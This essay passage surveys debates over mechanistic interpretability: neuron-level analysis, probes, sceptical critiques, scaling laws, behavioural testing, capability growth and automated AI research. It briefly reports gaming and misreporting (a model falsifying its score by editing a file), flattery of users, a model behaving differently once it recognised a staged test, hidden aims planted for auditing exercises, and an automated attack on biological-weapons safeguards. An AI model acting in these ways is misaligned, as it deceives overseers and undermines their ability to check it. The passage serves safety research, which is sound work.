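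Some support has come from outside Goodfire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic examined both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in a small Llama model fires for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about password-cracking software and one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it adds the word "John", for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

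Nanda's other objection is harder to answer, because it would apply even if every neuron had a clear meaning. A neuron for pointed objects might be part of a harmful plan when it fires together with one for socks. Large sets of production rules have the same problem, since a person can read every rule without foreseeing how the rules will interact.

### Losing to a simpler method

Sparse autoencoders suffered a setback in March 2025, when Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that they did worse than a simple probe at spotting harmful intent in users' messages. The team gave them a lower priority. In December, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, it announced a broader shift from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working on specific safety problems and measuring progress on them. It would try the simplest method first, even if that method explained less. Anthropic's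 interpretability team describes a similar shift, from mapping mechanisms to applying its methods to real models.

The result is less surprising than it sounds, because someone who trains a probe to detect harmful intent already knows what to look for and has labelled examples, while a sparse autoencoder has to represent everything in the activations without labels for any particular question. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found much the same with single neurons, which usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers. But the neurons helped an auditor find behaviours that someone had hidden in a model, and a probe can't do that unless the auditor already suspects what to look for.

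They also examined "unlearning", which developers use to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge without removing it. A test of the model's answers could easily miss this, because a model that still contains a fact may give the same wrong answer as one that has lost it.

### Too complex to explain?

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott cite DeepMind's result as one failure among many. They think mechanistic interpretability rests on the mistaken assumption that a network works by steps a person could grasp. They see networks as complex systems like the weather, which meteorologists forecast without tracking molecules.

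They also argue that advanced models are too large for a short explanation to capture. An advanced model's parameters fill terabytes, while a person can work with an explanation of perhaps a paragraph, or about a kilobyte. Such an explanation would have to compress the model about a billion times. If that were possible, they say, engineers could have built a much smaller model.

Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument that a whole model can't be compressed into a paragraph is weaker than it seems, because researchers can explain one part of a model at a time. Gao and colleagues' quotation-mark circuit, for example, is small enough to describe in a few lines. The difficulty is knowing which parts matter. Hendrycks and Hiscott are more convincing when they say that compression drops the exceptions, since these are often the dangerous cases. A summary of how KataGo plays Go could have been right about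 nearly every position and still have left out its failure to recognise rings of stones.

Their survey of past methods also describes explanations that looked good until researchers tested them under new conditions. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly influenced a network, hardly changed when researchers replaced some of the network's layers with random numbers. In the language model BERT, a neuron that seemed to have a clear meaning on one set of sentences responded to quite different sentences in another set. Researchers at DeepMind spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model that handled one task, but those parts did worse after a slight change in the task's format.

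Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to start from patterns across many neurons and use them to detect and change traits such as honesty. This is closer to their opponents' work than their essay's title suggests. For instance, Gurnee and colleagues' J-space also consists of directions spread across many neurons.

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), the Stanford linguist Christopher Potts responds to a range of sceptics. He argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and biologists haven't given up on understanding living things. This argument is too quick, because Jonas and Kording had a complete recording of a chip that people had designed and still learned little about it from the standard methods. Potts makes a stronger case when he lists improvements that came from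 studying networks, such as better ways to represent each word's position in a transformer, which helped make today's long context windows possible.

Potts concedes a great deal on safety. When GPT-4o began flattering its users to an extreme degree, people noticed it from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit responsible for it. In August 2025 Potts felt he still had no success story. Later work has come closer, but not quite produced one. The J-lens gave a sign that Opus 4.6 was falsifying its score, but anyone could also have caught this by reading the file it edited. In the case of the model with a concealed aim, researchers had trained the model to have that aim.

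### A physics of learning

Simon, Kunin and colleagues are optimistic for another reason in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026). They expect a mathematical theory of training, which they call learning mechanics, to play the role of physics for neural networks, and mechanistic interpretability to play the role of biology. They argue that everything about training can be measured, so the obstacle is complexity rather than hidden information.

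Part of their evidence is that simple laws already describe some overall results of training. In one well-known type, a model's prediction error falls as a power of the computing used to train it:

error ∝ C^(−0.05)

If the error is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the amount of computing, then ten times as much computing multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. The exponent varies from case to case. Simon and colleagues also study idealised networks of infinite width, whose mathematics is simpler, much as physicists treat a gas as having infinitely many particles.

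A company can use a law like this to judge whether a bigger training run is worth the money, but not to predict whether the resulting model will lie about a bug, because models with the same error can behave in many different ways. Lillicrap and Kording's objection to the gas comparison also applies here, since gas particles are interchangeable and a network's parameters aren't. Simon and colleagues accept that their theory won't describe everything, but they hope it will give interpretability firmer foundations and help regulators describe what they want to regulate. If they are right, the theory could show which internal structures to expect after training, but researchers would still have to look for them in each model.

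### Testing without understanding

Doctors prescribed aspirin for more than seventy years before John Vane showed how it works. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* makes a similar comparison with steam engines, which people used long before they understood thermodynamics. If careful trials are enough for a medicine, perhaps careful tests of behaviour are enough for an AI system.

Tests in which large teams of people and AI systems try to make a model fail are certainly the best tool available now. Potts says he would rely on them in the near term if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks. He would invest in interpretability for the longer term, because he expects the tests to start failing as the stakes rise.

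Rare failures are one reason to agree with him. If a model passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about one in 1,000. At that rate, a model that handles a million conversations a day could still fail about a thousand times a day. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure, and the tests have to resemble real use.

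The comparison with medicine also assumes that what is being tested behaves the same way in a trial as outside it. That is true of aspirin, which can't tell that it is in a trial, but may not be true of an AI model. Sonnet 4.5 recognised a staged blackmail scenario as fictional and behaved slightly worse when researchers removed that recognition. Amodei compares relying on behaviour to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, which may be informative but isn't reliable. Reading a model's chain of thought used to offer some protection, but OpenAI reports that this has become harder with GPT-6 Astra.

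Drug regulators get years to watch how an approved medicine performs, whereas a developer may replace a model within months. So behavioural testing can suffice where failures are visible and mistakes are easy to correct. It is weakest when a capable system has a reason to look good, which is when people most want interpretability.

### Comparing the two rates

People who describe interpretability and capability as being in a race usually have figures only for capability. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes 50% of the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put GPT-4, from 2023, at 3.5 minutes and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 214 minutes. Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in the spring of 2026. METR's January figures imply that the horizon has doubled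 every 89 days since 2024, or grown about 17-fold a year. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute later put the doubling time at about four months, which is 8-fold growth a year.

These figures come mostly from software tasks, and they describe work that a model fails half the time. METR found a flaw in its method that had inflated some recent values by as much as a fifth, and it considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring values above 16 hours.

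ARC-AGI-3, the latest of ARC Prize's puzzle benchmarks, consists of small interactive games whose rules the player must discover. People can solve all of them. According to ARC Prize, the best model scored 0.5% at the launch in March 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. Astra scored 99.9% the same day with a different harness, the software that presents the game and manages the model's memory. OpenAI had designed some of that harness's features, so 62.7% is the fairer figure to compare with earlier models, though few people would have predicted even that in March.

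Interpretability has figures too, but they measure different things.

| Measure | Figure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Features found in Claude 3 Sonnet | 30 million, of perhaps a billion or more | Whether the model uses them |
| Prompts for which an attribution graph gave satisfying insight | About a quarter | Long tasks and most of the mechanism |
| GPT-2 XL neurons with one main meaning | About 70% of a sample | What neurons do in combination |
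| Qwen3-32B poles with one main job | About 90% | The same, and the unexplained remainder |

None of these interpretability measures can be compared directly with METR's measure of capability, which is in hours. Percentages also have a ceiling, so a field that explains 90% of the neurons in every new model will appear to have stopped improving. But the unexplained 10% contains more neurons in a larger model, and that model can do more with them. Chris Olah, a founder of the field, has said that a large part of what networks contain may be "effectively unobservable dark matter". If so, explaining a high percentage of the observable part would still leave much of the network unexplained.

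"Falling behind" therefore needs a definition. One option is to measure explanation on the same scale as capability.

1. *Choose.* Researchers collect runs in which a current model did something unexpected, such as cheating, on tasks that would take a person ten minutes, an hour or a day.
2. *Explain.* Investigators get a fixed budget, say two days and a set amount of computing, to identify the internal cause.
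3. *Intervene.* They change that cause and run the task many times. The explanation passes only if the behaviour changes as predicted, and more often than after a random change of the same size.
4. *Compare.* The explanation horizon is the task length at which they succeed half the time.

Suppose a model's time horizon grows from 16 hours to 128 hours in a year, while the explanation horizon grows from 5 minutes to 10. Interpretability would have improved but still fallen further behind capability, because the ratio of the time horizon to the explanation horizon would have risen from 192 to 768.

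This measure would miss misbehaviour that nobody noticed, so a second one is needed. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team planted a fault in a model and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. Developers could repeat this with each new model and compare auditors who can see its internals with auditors who can't. If the second group finds 8 of 20 planted faults and the first finds 14, access to the internals adds 6. If it adds only 2 on the next model, the tools are falling behind, regardless of how many neurons have been labelled. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, so the change from one model to the next would be more informative than the result for any single model.

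### AI that studies AI

Researchers might keep up if AI did most of the work, and it already does some. Cammarata used AI tools to reread the neurons of GPT-2 XL. Because the model hadn't changed since 2023, the improvement over earlier readings must have come from better tools, more labour or a looser standard. Anthropic reports on its *Alignment Science Blog* that AI agents outperformed human researchers at training a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one. An automated system also tried to get round the safeguards that stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons. It beat the best human attempt in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied in the other, and it took a day or two where the human competitions had taken weeks or months.

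Interpretability may be easier to speed up than capability research. A company may need thousands of chips for weeks to find out whether a new training method works at full scale, and a cleverer researcher can't make that test much shorter. An AI agent needs only a modest amount of computing and a set of texts to describe a neuron, and thousands of agents can work on different neurons at once.

But in each of these successes, a program could score the result, such as whether the strong model did better or the safeguard held. Capability research has plenty of such scores. Interpretability has them for detection and simulation, but not for whether an explanation covers everything that matters. Researchers had spent years improving the reconstruction error and sparsity of autoencoders, but DeepMind found that the autoencoders still did worse than a probe on a practical task. A thousand agents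 could make the same mistake of improving the wrong scores, only much faster.

The work that people still have to do limits how much AI can speed up research. Suppose AI does 90% of the work in capability research ten times as fast, and people do the remaining 10% at the old pace. A project then takes 0.09 + 0.10, or 19% of the original time, so it is about five times as fast. If AI can do only 60% of the work in interpretability at that speed, a project takes 0.06 + 0.40, or 46% of the original time, and is only about twice as fast. The percentages are invented, but they show why a better way to score explanations might help the field more than a better autoencoder.

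The quality of automated research is another limit. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* describes a system that wrote three complete papers for a workshop, one of which passed peer review. Its common failures included undeveloped ideas, faulty code and invented citations. The system's makers expect it to improve quickly, as such systems usually have. In interpretability, though, a faulty experiment can produce a convincing explanation of a mechanism that doesn't exist, and human researchers have already produced several such explanations.

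The AI explaining a model may also have faults. Anthropic found that teams of agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents. However, people can test an agent's explanations. If it claims that a group of neurons makes a model hide its mistakes, a person can switch those neurons off, run the model a few hundred times and count how often it admits mistakes. This check takes far less time than finding the neurons did, but it covers only the explanations the agent offers.
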